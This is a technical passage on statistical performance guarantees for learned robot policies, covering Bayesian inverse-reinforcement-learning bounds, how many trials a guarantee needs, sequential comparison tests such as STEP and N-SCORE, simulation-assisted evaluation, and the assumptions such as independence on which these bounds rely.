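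With eight features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and weights whose absolute values sum to 1, the loss is at most 10. Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 9,200 demonstrations to guarantee a loss below 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of this kind that depends on how much the demonstrations vary, but its margin still shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of demonstrations.

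The bound would be loose even if the demonstrator's feature counts were known exactly, because it assumes the worst possible weights, which are all on the feature where robot and demonstrator differ most. If the owner happened to fill the shelf from the left and the arm fills it from the right, the worst-case reward depends only on which side is filled first. Niekum objects that the bound ignores how likely such a reward is, given what the demonstrator did.

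### Sampling the rewards that fit

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead weigh each reward by how well it explains the demonstrations D. They start from a prior distribution over rewards, P(R), and use Bayes' rule to get a posterior,

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R).

This requires a model of how people demonstrate. Brown and Niekum assume that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

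exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c·Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. The number c measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At c = 0 the choices are random, and at very large c they are almost perfect. A demonstrator who follows this rule is called *Boltzmann-rational*.

Suppose the cup arm's owner is either careful or hurried. A careful owner values a detour around the glasses at 0.9 and the direct route over them at 0.3. A hurried owner values the detour at 0.7 and the direct route at 0.9. With c = 5, a careful owner demonstrates the detour 95% of the time and a hurried one 27% of the time. If both types were equally likely at the start, the probability that the owner is hurried falls to 7.4% after two detours and 2.2% after three.

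An arm that takes the detour has a loss of 0 if the owner is careful and 0.2 if she is hurried. The 95% value-at-risk of its loss is the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most 5%. It is therefore 0.2 after two demonstrations and 0 after three.

Real tasks have too many possible rewards to list, so Brown and Niekum sample them.

1. Make a small random change to the current weights, solve the task for the new weights, and compute how likely they make the demonstrations.
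2. Accept or reject the change according to how the new weights compare with the old ones. Over many repetitions, the weights visited form a sample from the posterior. This technique is called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*.
3. Compute the policy's loss under each sampled reward.
4. Sort the losses and take one slightly above the chosen percentile as an upper confidence bound on the value-at-risk.

In the grid experiments, 10,000 repetitions left about 495 samples after thinning. The simple estimate of the 95% value-at-risk would be the 471st smallest loss. The method uses the 478th instead, which gives 95% confidence that the bound is at least as high as the true value-at-risk, if the samples are independent. This confidence level covers only the error from using a limited number of samples, which more computing can reduce, while the 95% in the value-at-risk covers the uncertainty about what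 the owner wants.

### Grid and driving experiments

Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight types of terrain, where the robot had to infer the reward for each type. Each move had a 70% chance of going in the intended direction. The table compares their bounds with Syed and Schapire's for policies learned by one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms.

| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
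|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 99% value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 |

All three of Syed and Schapire's figures are above the largest possible loss of 10, so they guarantee nothing. Brown and Niekum report that Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which their own bound reached with one. The formula in Brown and Niekum's appendix gives about 11,800 with these settings, but their bound still needs about four orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations.

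The 95% value-at-risk bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of cases. The test was favourable because the true rewards came from the uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, and the demonstrations were optimal. When the simulated demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bounds remained accurate for c above 1 and up to 10. At c = 50, they were often too low because the method treated mistakes as evidence about the reward. Earlier researchers had used values of c from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations.

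The driving experiment shows how worst-case reasoning can favour the wrong policy. Brown and Niekum judged three policies using a demonstration of 100 steps of simulated motorway driving that avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. The reward features recorded only the car's lane and whether it was in a collision.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95% value-at-risk bound |
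|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case method, which here used the observed feature counts without a sampling margin, ranked the safe driver last. A car is always in some lane but collides only occasionally, so a preference for the right lane produces the largest difference in feature counts. The Bayesian method ranked the policies correctly because the demonstrator had repeatedly steered away from other cars, which someone who cared only about lanes would be unlikely to do.

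The posterior can also guide the search for a policy. In a small grid example, Brown and Niekum changed one action at a time to reduce the 99% value-at-risk, and the resulting policy avoided a type of terrain that might have a very low reward. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) optimises a mix of expected return and conditional value-at-risk over the posterior, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends this to continuous states and actions. However the user chose the policy, they don't need to hold back demonstrations for a final test, because the posterior already takes all of them into account. But the user should compute the final bound from fresh posterior samples, since a long search can overfit the samples it used.

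### Learning from images and preferences

The sampling method has to solve the task again for every proposed reward. This is quick on a small grid, but it can take more than ten hours of training for one sample in a video game played from images. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, a method that removes this step.

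Instead of asking how likely each action was, Bayesian REX uses rankings of whole demonstrations. If a proposed reward gives demonstrations i and j total rewards of Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the probability that a person prefers j is

exp(βRⱼ) / ( exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ) ),

where β measures how reliable the preferences are. Computing this requires only adding up rewards along recorded trials. The demonstrations can also be poor, as long as the ranking is right.

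To get features from images, Brown and colleagues train a neural network on the demonstrations. The network learns to predict the action between two frames, the next frame and the time separating two frames, to reconstruct the image, and to match the rankings. They then freeze everything except the last layer, which leaves 64 features with one weight each. The feature totals for each demonstration stay fixed, so testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications. With 12 demonstrations and all 66 pairwise preferences between them, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

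Policies trained on the average sampled reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games, without access to the score. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the learned policy averaged 391. However, the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores, so the rankings contained no human mistakes.

Brown and colleagues then computed 95% lower bounds on the expected return of several policies. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the bounds ranked four partly trained players correctly. A policy that did nothing had the highest average predicted return because it survived for almost 100,000 steps, but its lower bound was −1,557, far below the others.

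The results for Breakout were less reliable. The table includes two of the four partly trained players, a policy trained on the single most probable reward, and a policy that never released the ball.

| Breakout policy | True score | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest player | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best partly trained player | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
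| Never releases the ball | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the policy that never played had a higher bound than the weakest player, and the best policy had the lowest bound. None of the demonstrations had reached the top rows of bricks, so hitting them could still be bad under the posterior. Adding one trial of each of the last two policies to the ranking corrected the order.

These bounds are in units of the learned reward, not game points. They can help a user compare policies, but the user cannot conclude from them that a policy will score at least 30 in Breakout. Similarly, the cup arm's owner could not tell from a bound of 17.1 how many cups the arm will break.

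### Deciding when to stop demonstrating

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) divides the loss by the performance gap between the best policy and a random one, which makes the threshold easier to interpret. A threshold of 0.3 means that the robot may lose at most 30% of that gap. The robot asks for demonstrations until its bound on the 95% value-at-risk falls below the threshold.

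In a simulated five-by-five grid, the bounds were close to zero after five or six demonstrations. For a threshold of 0.1, Trinh and colleagues calculate that Abbeel and Ng's formula would require 1,624,056 demonstrations. The comparison is rough because Trinh and colleagues put 0.1 into the formula as a raw loss rather than a share of the gap.

Eleven people also taught the robot in the grid and in a driving simulation. With a threshold of 0.3, they had to demonstrate actions in 22% of the states in the grid and 25% in the driving task. Two simpler stopping rules needed between 45% and 69%. Between 8% and 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal. In a separate simulation, the robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

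A robot can save more effort by choosing which demonstrations to request. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that requests demonstrations to reduce the value-at-risk of the robot's loss. Trinh and colleagues found that asking about the state with the highest risk cut the number of states needed by about 13%. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues point out that the risk in one state may come from a decision much later in the trial, where a demonstration would be more useful. Their method chooses the demonstration expected to reveal the most about where the robot's policy goes wrong.

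Bajgar and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds a policy whose loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, and they bound the expected number of queries this takes. For a grid of 100 states with four actions, γ = 0.9, c = 4 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion queries. In their experiments on ten-by-ten grids, a variant of the method reached that standard after about 50 queries. The bound is therefore too loose to help in planning how many demonstrations to collect.

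### Bayesian and frequentist confidence

The guarantees in earlier sections are *frequentist*, meaning they limit the error rate over random data sets, whatever the truth is. The Bayesian methods treat the data as fixed and the reward as uncertain, so 95% confidence is a degree of belief that depends on the prior.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 cup arms, 960 to careful owners and 40 to hurried ones, and uses these proportions as its prior. Before any demonstrations, each owner has a 4% probability of being hurried, so the 95% value-at-risk of the detour's loss is already 0. That bound is wrong for every hurried owner, but they are only 4% of owners, which is within the 5% error that the guarantee allows. A frequentist guarantee would have to hold for hurried owners too.

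Demonstrations reduce the influence of the prior but do not remove it. In the earlier example, three detours brought the probability of a hurried owner down to 2.2%. If the prior probability had been 90%, the same detours would have brought it down only to 17%, and the bound would have been 0.2. No number of demonstrations can reveal a preference that has zero probability under the prior. If the features leave out noise, for example, the arm cannot learn that its owner hates the sound of clinking cups.

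### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The assumed value of c matters just as much. At c = 50, a single detour would cut the probability that the owner is hurried from one half to about one in 22,000. If hurried owners sometimes take the detour out of habit, that confidence is unjustified, and more demonstrations of the same habit would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

People also make systematic mistakes that no value of c describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated several kinds of mistake and found that reward inference was far worse when the robot assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational than when it knew the type of irrationality. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond that range. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

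*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions about human behaviour, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. So although no model of people is perfect, a slightly wrong one need not rule out a guarantee. But to correct the bound for this error, a user would need to know how wrong the model is.

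Brown and Niekum acknowledge that their method needs a suitable value of c, and they leave tuning it to future work. They add that a user can substitute a different prior or model of the demonstrator. Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage to estimate how reliable each demonstrator is. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the sampling has converged. The guarantee is therefore conditional. The argument for using it anyway is that the worst-case alternative needs thousands of demonstrations and may still favor a reckless driver.

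*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) returns to worst-case reasoning, but narrows the set of rewards to those compatible with all of several imperfect demonstrators. The method needs no prior, but the user must know how suboptimal each demonstrator is. The paper also proves that, in some cases, two standard ways of fitting one reward to all the demonstrations keep a constant error while the error of its own method becomes arbitrarily small. One of the two is a ranking method like the one behind Bayesian REX.

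For the cup arm, the owner can avoid these assumptions in the final test. She may not be able to write down a reward, but she can probably say whether a finished trial was acceptable. If she judges independent trials of a fixed policy, the Clopper–Pearson method uses her pass-or-fail verdicts to give a lower bound on how often she would approve. The posterior can still help her choose which policy to test and decide when to stop demonstrating. Errors in the posterior may lead to extra trials, but they don't weaken the guarantee.

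## How many trials a guarantee costs

Testing a finished policy on the robot avoids many of the assumptions in the methods above, but running the trials takes time. If each trial with the cup arm takes two minutes, including putting the cup back, 30 trials take an hour and 3,000 take 100 hours. The number of trials required depends on the error probability, the margin between the observed average and the bound, and the threshold. It also depends on how far the policy's true performance is above the threshold, which the user doesn't know beforehand.

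### Confidence, margin and threshold

Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower bound a distance t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the average return. Solving for the number of trials gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2t²).

At δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.10 takes 150 trials, 0.05 takes 600, and 0.01 takes about 15,000. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed, because the random error in an average over n trials shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

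Raising confidence takes far fewer extra trials than narrowing the margin, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 1.5 times as many trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes 4.6 times as many. A workshop that increased its 600 trials to about 2,760 could keep its margin of 0.05 and be wrong only once in a million data sets. If it kept δ at 0.05 and used the extra trials to narrow the margin instead, the margin would only shrink to 0.023.

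These figures hold for any returns between 0 and 1. Pass-or-fail testing requires fewer trials when the success rate is high. For an observed rate of 90%, the Clopper–Pearson bound reaches a margin of 0.01 after roughly 2,700 trials instead of 15,000.

The cheapest test for a high success rate allows no failures at all. A policy with a true success rate of exactly ρ− gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability ρ−ⁿ, and a worse policy is less likely to. For this probability to be at most δ, the user needs

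n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/ρ−).

| Required success rate | Trials, δ = 0.05 | Trials, δ = 0.01 | Trials, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

At δ = 0.05, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the permitted failure rate, so each additional nine in the threshold requires ten times as many trials. For the crate, guaranteeing a drop rate of at most one in a thousand would take 2,995 trials, or 100 hours, without a drop.

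All these figures are for trials of the policy itself. A guarantee based on records from another policy may need far more data, as in the advertising example with its 2 million simulated website visitors. On mountain car, the exact bound first led to an improved policy at 900 trials.

### The chance that a good policy passes

A test that bad policies rarely pass may also reject good ones. A policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails only a tenth as often as a 99% threshold allows, but it passes the 299-trial test only 74% of the time. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time passes the 29-trial test for a 90% threshold only 23% of the time.

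A longer test that allows some failures has more power. The user picks a number of trials and a maximum number of failures such that a policy exactly at the threshold would pass with probability at most δ. This is equivalent to requiring the Clopper–Pearson lower bound to reach the threshold. For a 99% threshold, 473 trials with at most one failure satisfy this condition, and a policy with a 99.9% success rate passes 92% of the time.

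The number of trials needed grows quickly as a policy's true success rate approaches the threshold. For each true success rate, the table gives the fewest trials with which a policy has at least an 80% chance of passing a test of a 90% threshold, again at δ = 0.05.

| True success rate | Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 46 | 1 | 92% |
| 97% | 76 | 3 | 81% |
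| 95% | 179 | 11 | 81% |
| 92% | About 1,300 | About 110 | 80% |

In the 179-trial test, a policy with a success rate of exactly 90% would pass 4.9% of the time. In the next shorter test, which has 167 trials and allows at most 10 failures, a policy with a 95% success rate would pass 78% of the time. Slightly longer tests are no better, because the limit stays at 11 failures until the test reaches 191 trials. With 185 trials, the 95% policy's chance of passing is also 78%.

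For graded returns, Hoeffding's inequality can limit both kinds of error. If the true performance is Δ above the threshold, a good policy fails the test with probability at most β when

n ≥ ( √ln(1/δ) + √ln(1/β) )² / (2Δ²).

With Δ = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.2, this gives about 1,800 trials. That is ten times the number for pass-or-fail trials at the same gap, because the formula must hold for every distribution of returns between 0 and 1.

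To plan any of these tests, the user has to guess the policy's true performance. A few pilot trials can help with that guess, but trials used to choose the length of the final test shouldn't count toward its result.

### How many trials researchers run

Robot-learning papers usually report far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robots with multi-fingered hands, covers 113 papers on methods, of which 89 describe experiments on real robots. Nineteen of these do not report the number of trials. In the 39 that report it for each task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Another 24 report only a total for the whole experiment, ranging from 12 to 750. Papers have become slightly more likely to report the number, but the median has stayed near 20 every year since 2024.

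The pattern is similar for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. It contrasts them with a study of "large behavior models", which used 50 to 200 trials per condition and a detailed statistical analysis.

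Even perfect results from a small experiment support only a weak guarantee. Ten successes in ten trials give a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.74 on the success rate, and 20 successes in 20 trials give 0.86, which is still too low to support a claim of 90% success at that confidence.

A high-confidence guarantee requires many trials, even when they are carefully planned. For example, *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) reports 20 trials per method on three industrial tasks, spread evenly over five variations in the position and orientation of the parts. The even spread prevents one easy position from dominating the result but leaves only four trials per variation.

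Small experiments are also poor at comparing policies. If one policy succeeds 70% of the time and another 60%, the worse one will do at least as well in about three out of ten experiments with 20 trials per policy. *Physical AI* calculates that telling these two rates apart takes about 356 trials per policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. It also mentions an audit of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, in which many claimed improvements were not statistically significant.

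*RoboLab* (2026), which introduces another simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task to draw conclusions about individual tasks. It uses 10 per task, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±30 percentage points for a success rate near 50%. Averages over all the tasks are more precise because they combine many more trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) argues that researchers should also report the starting conditions, the criteria for success and how the robot failed.

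Ten trials may be enough to show that a new method can work, but not to guarantee performance above a high threshold or to rank two policies of similar quality.

### Checking the results early

A user who plans 179 trials may want to stop after 60 if the robot has hardly failed, or add more if the policy narrowly misses the threshold. With an ordinary test, either choice can push the error rate above δ, because every additional check gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck.

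GS and colleagues list how many trials it takes to certify a 95% success rate at 90% confidence. The policy needs 45 trials if it has no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two, 132 with three, and 2,275 with 100. They suggest adding trials adaptively, as long as certification still looks possible. But each number is valid only if the user fixed it in advance. If a user checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials and stops at the first pass, a policy with a failure rate just above 5% will pass about 20% of the time, twice the permitted rate. If the user could keep checking forever, such a policy would almost certainly pass.

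A *sequential test* is designed to account for repeated checks. The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas can provide one. To test a threshold of 0.9, the workshop can start with one unit of imaginary money, multiply it by 0.95/0.9 (about 1.056) after each success and halve it after each failure. This bet is fair if the success rate is exactly 0.9. The workshop accepts the policy as soon as the money reaches 1/δ = 20. It can check after every trial because no rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average.

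A policy that never fails passes this test after 56 trials, and each failure adds about 14 more. A policy with a true success rate of 99% needs about 65 trials on average, and one with 95% needs about 180. The fixed test takes 179 trials for the 95% policy but rejects it 19% of the time, whereas the sequential test will eventually accept it. The workshop can also abandon a policy at any point without causing a false acceptance.

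However, the sequential test sometimes takes much longer than average. Even a policy that never fails needs 56 trials, compared with 29 in the no-failure test, because letting the workshop continue after a failure gives an inadequate policy more chances to pass.

### Comparing two policies

Often the threshold is the current policy's success rate, and the user wants to limit the probability of declaring a new policy better when it isn't. Both success rates are unknown, so both policies need trials.

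*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for this problem. The user chooses δ and N, the maximum number of trials per policy. A computer then works out a stopping rule before the robot starts.

1. Divide the error probability equally among the N rounds. Each round consists of one trial of each policy.
2. For each round, list every possible pair of success counts.
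3. Compute how likely each pair would be if both policies had the same true success rate, and repeat this for many possible rates.
4. Mark as many pairs as possible as reasons to stop, while keeping the total probability of a false result within the share of δ available up to that round.

With δ = 0.05 and N = 50, each round adds 0.001 to the permitted error. Suppose the new policy succeeds in all of the first five rounds and the old one fails in all of them. If both had the same success rate, this would happen with probability at most (1/4)⁵, or about 0.00098, so the rule can stop the test there. If the results are still unclear after N rounds, the test ends without a decision.

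In simulations, repeatedly applying Barnard's test, an ordinary test for comparing two success rates, produced too many false results. STEP kept the error rate within the permitted 5% and came closer to that limit than two older sequential methods, which generally helped it decide sooner.

Snyder and colleagues then applied STEP to results from real robots.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy before a decision |
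|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, before and after more training | 56% and 92% | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different models | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

The researchers ran 50 trials per policy for the towel and the spill, and most of them were unnecessary. For the carrot, they estimate they would have needed to allow up to 500 trials per policy to confirm differences of eight or nine percentage points.

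Setting a high maximum number of rounds, N, adds few trials when the difference is large. Raising N from 50 to 500 increased the number of trials for the towel task only from 19 to 23. The guarantee covers only the N planned rounds, so a generous maximum is better than a low one that may be reached without a decision.

STEP's claimed saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential tests. It comes from comparing two models on three simulated tasks, where STEP needed 392 trials per model, the older tests needed 554 and 578, and a fixed plan would have used 1,500. Most of STEP's advantage came from a very hard task, in which one model never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. On the two easier tasks, one of the older tests needed slightly fewer trials than STEP.

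### Scores beyond success or failure

A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish a robot that drops the cup just above the shelf from one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* presents a sequential test called N-SCORE, which can use partial credit or any other score between 0 and 1. It starts with one unit of evidence and, after each pair of trials, multiplies the evidence by

1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score),

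where ξ is between 0 and 1. If the new policy scores 0.8, the old one scores 0.5 and ξ is 0.5, the evidence grows by 15%. If the scores are the other way round, it shrinks by 15%.

If the new policy is no better on average, the evidence does not grow on average. By the same betting argument, the user can stop and declare the new policy better once the evidence reaches 1/δ. A large ξ makes the evidence grow faster but also makes bad results reduce it more, so N-SCORE sets ξ from the distribution of earlier scores.

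The paper's argument supports the usual guarantee that, if the new policy is no better, the test favours it with probability at most δ. The theorem states this the wrong way round, as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better once the test has favoured it.

The table shows how many trials the tests needed to compare policies on five simulated and five real tasks, using data from the study of large behavior models. The counts include the trials of both policies. The partial-credit scores had six to eight levels.

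| Method | Simulated trials | Hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

N-SCORE used 70% fewer simulated trials and 43% fewer hardware trials than the fixed plan. But the older betting method did about as well, and slightly better on hardware, so most of the additional saving over STEP came from the more detailed scores. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage when comparing four policies with continuous scores. It separated all of them with 1,419 trials, while the older method couldn't separate two of them after 1,881. When trials were scored only as success or failure, STEP was still faster than both methods.

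Partial credit can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose the cup arm earns 0.25 each for gripping, lifting, carrying and placing the cup. A policy that always drops the cup at the last step averages 0.75. Another that completes the task 60% of the time and otherwise fails to grip the cup averages 0.60. The test would favour the policy that never puts a cup on the shelf, and more trials would increase the statistical confidence in that result. The user should choose scores that reflect what the robot is for, even if other scores would give a faster decision.

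Completion times also give more information than success or failure alone. Arkhangelskiy compared four models on a real arm that moved objects between bins. He used the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, the largest gap between two models' curves showing what share of attempts had succeeded by each time. With 25 to 30 runs per model and object, a test based on this statistic detected two differences that pass-or-fail measures missed. He estimates that a paired pass-or-fail test would need 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs per object to detect a five-percentage-point difference in success rate.

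The saving comes partly from the long runs, which each contained many separate placements. The test also shows only that the two sets of completion times differ. One policy may be faster at first while the other completes more placements in the end, so the user has to decide which matters more. The test's error rate relies on a bootstrap, so the guarantee is approximate.

### Adding simulated trials

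Simulated trials are much cheaper than hardware trials, but the basic bounds of Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces the real robot's behaviour exactly. They also give versions that allow for a mismatch, but the user must specify its maximum size. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents SureSim, a method that instead measures the simulator's error and corrects for it.

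Suppose the workshop defines 760 test situations, each with a particular cup and starting position. It simulates all of them and runs 60, chosen at random, on the real arm as well. The estimate of real performance is

average simulated score in all 760 situations + average of (real score − simulated score) in the 60 paired situations.

If the simulated average is 0.88 and the real arm scores 0.05 lower on average than the simulator in the paired situations, the estimate is 0.83. The simulator can be wrong in any way, since the paired trials correct its average error.

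To get a finite-sample interval, SureSim assigns each situation a number, starting with its simulated score. If the situation also has a real trial, SureSim adds the real score minus the simulated score, multiplied by 760/60 (about 12.7) because only 60 of the 760 situations have real trials. The average of these numbers equals the estimate above, and the betting method turns them into a confidence interval. The interval is exact if all the situations are independent draws from the distribution the robot will face and those with real trials are chosen from them at random.

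The simulator helps only if it predicts which situations are hard for the real robot. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the real scores, so the differences vary less than the real scores only when r exceeds 0.5. Extra simulated trials eventually make almost no difference, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials.

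The researchers took a policy that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a toy tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. They repeatedly drew 60 objects for the paired trials and added as many as 700 simulation-only trials. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. The researchers estimated that this saved over 25% of the hardware trials needed to reach the same precision without simulation. Each object's real score was the average of five trials, so 60 objects still required 300 hardware trials.

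For π0, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%. Without the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim saved no trials. The simulator reflected the difficulty of the hardest position but could not predict the smaller differences between the other three.

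These experiments do not fully meet the conditions for an exact guarantee. The additional simulated objects came from existing libraries of 3D models, while the paired objects came from the laboratory's own collection. If the library objects are easier to grasp, the simulated average will be too high for the laboratory's objects, and the paired trials will not correct this. The researchers removed library objects with no counterpart in their collection but acknowledge that no large library of matched real and simulated objects exists yet.

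They also checked the intervals by treating one simulator setting as reality and another as the simulation. An alternative method that relies on an estimated variance gave narrow intervals, but these intervals appeared to miss the true average more often as the number of simulated trials grew.

SureSim can therefore save perhaps a quarter of the hardware trials when the simulator is reasonably good. It cannot replace the 2,995 trials needed to guarantee a 99.9% success rate. If the real arm drops one crate in a thousand, 60 paired trials will contain no real drops 94% of the time, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the simulator predicts drops.

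## When the assumptions behind the guarantee fail

The 5% error probability in a guarantee covers only bad luck in the sample. It doesn't cover the chance that the robot's real work differs from the tests, that the records contain mistakes, or that the score measures the wrong thing. Nearly every bound so far relies on four assumptions, and a workshop could violate any of them without noticing.

| Assumption | How the cup arm could break it |
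|---|---|
| Trials are independent | The operator runs all 100 trials in one afternoon, with the same light and camera position |
| The robot's work resembles the tests | The operator sets each cup down more neatly than customers will, or the gripper pads wear smooth after the tests |
| The records are accurate | A stuck sensor logs dropped cups as successes |
| The return measures what the user wants | A cup counts as placed if it is upright when the trial ends, even if it overhangs the shelf and falls a minute later |

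More trials of the same kind do not help, because they only narrow the margin around the wrong number.

### Trials that are not independent

Suppose an operator tests the cup arm in ten sessions of ten trials each, and it succeeds in 92 of the 100 trials. Light, camera position and the operator's habits vary between sessions, so results within a session have a correlation of, say, 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be for independent trials, so the 100 trials give only as much information as about 36 independent ones. As a rough guide, 36 independent trials with the same success rate would give a lower bound of about 0.80 instead of 0.860. If all the trials came from one session, the operator could not detect the correlation from the data.

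*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that tests other people's policies on ten real robots. In their experience, the measured success rate for one model and task can swing from 0% to 100% between runs, even with the same objects. One cause is the person who resets the scene. They compared testers who had recorded the training demonstrations, testers who had only read the instructions, and the developers of the models. The developers got better results because they noticed which placements had worked and favoured similar ones, though the positions still looked random. This breaks the assumptions that trials are independent and that the placements resemble those in normal use.

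One remedy is to lay a reference image over the live camera picture and have the tester move the objects until the two match. Results were more stable than with experienced testers, but the reference images come from the demonstrations. A bound from such trials therefore covers only starting positions like those in the demonstrations, which may not include every place a customer leaves a cup.

Randomizing the order of trials also helps. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which compares ways of fine-tuning robot models, runs all the policies from one starting position in random order before moving to the next position. The operator does not know which policy is running. Changes in light, wear or the operator's attention then affect all the policies about equally. This keeps the comparison fair, but a bound on one policy's success rate still depends on the conditions during the trials, such as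 the light.

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) treats repeated attempts as independent and resets both the task and the software between them to make this roughly true. It also requires a central service to prevent selective reporting. The bound is not valid if a laboratory publishes only its good runs, even if it resets the robot carefully between them.

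### When reality differs from the simulator

Vincent and colleagues calculate how much confidence a bound loses when real trials go worse than simulated ones. They measure the shift with a one-sided version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For returns, they subtract the share of real trials scoring at least x from the share of simulated trials scoring at least x, and take the largest difference over all scores x. For pass-or-fail trials, the statistic is the drop in success rate from simulation to reality.

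Suppose the cup arm's true success rate is 92% in simulation and 87% in reality, a shift of 0.05. With δ at 0.05, a Clopper–Pearson bound from 100 simulated trials will be above 87% in about 45% of experiments. With 1,000 simulated trials, the bound will be too high almost every time, because it moves closer to 92%.

Hoeffding's bound would almost never fail in the 100-trial example because its margin of 0.122 is much wider than the shift. But Vincent and colleagues advise against relying on a loose bound for protection and recommend a tight bound with an explicit allowance for the shift.

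For a success rate, the user subtracts the largest shift considered possible from the simulated lower bound. If simulated trials give a lower bound of 0.90 and the real rate may be up to 0.05 lower, the bound on the real rate is 0.85, still with 95% confidence. To claim 0.90 with the same allowance, the user needs a simulated bound of 0.95, which takes 59 trials without a failure instead of the 29 needed for a simulated bound of 0.90. Extra simulated trials are easy to run, but with an allowance of 0.05, no number of them can support a claim above 0.95.

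The allowance matters more for measures of the worst trials. At the 5% level, allowing for a shift of 0.05 makes the bounds on value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk useless, because the worst 5% of trials could all be disasters that never happen in simulation. Even an allowance of 0.03 raises the minimum number of trials for a value-at-risk bound from 59 to 149.

Vincent and colleagues tested the adjusted bound on the failure rate by varying the spread of the simulated Ant's starting states. Whenever the failure rate rose by no more than the allowance, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed.

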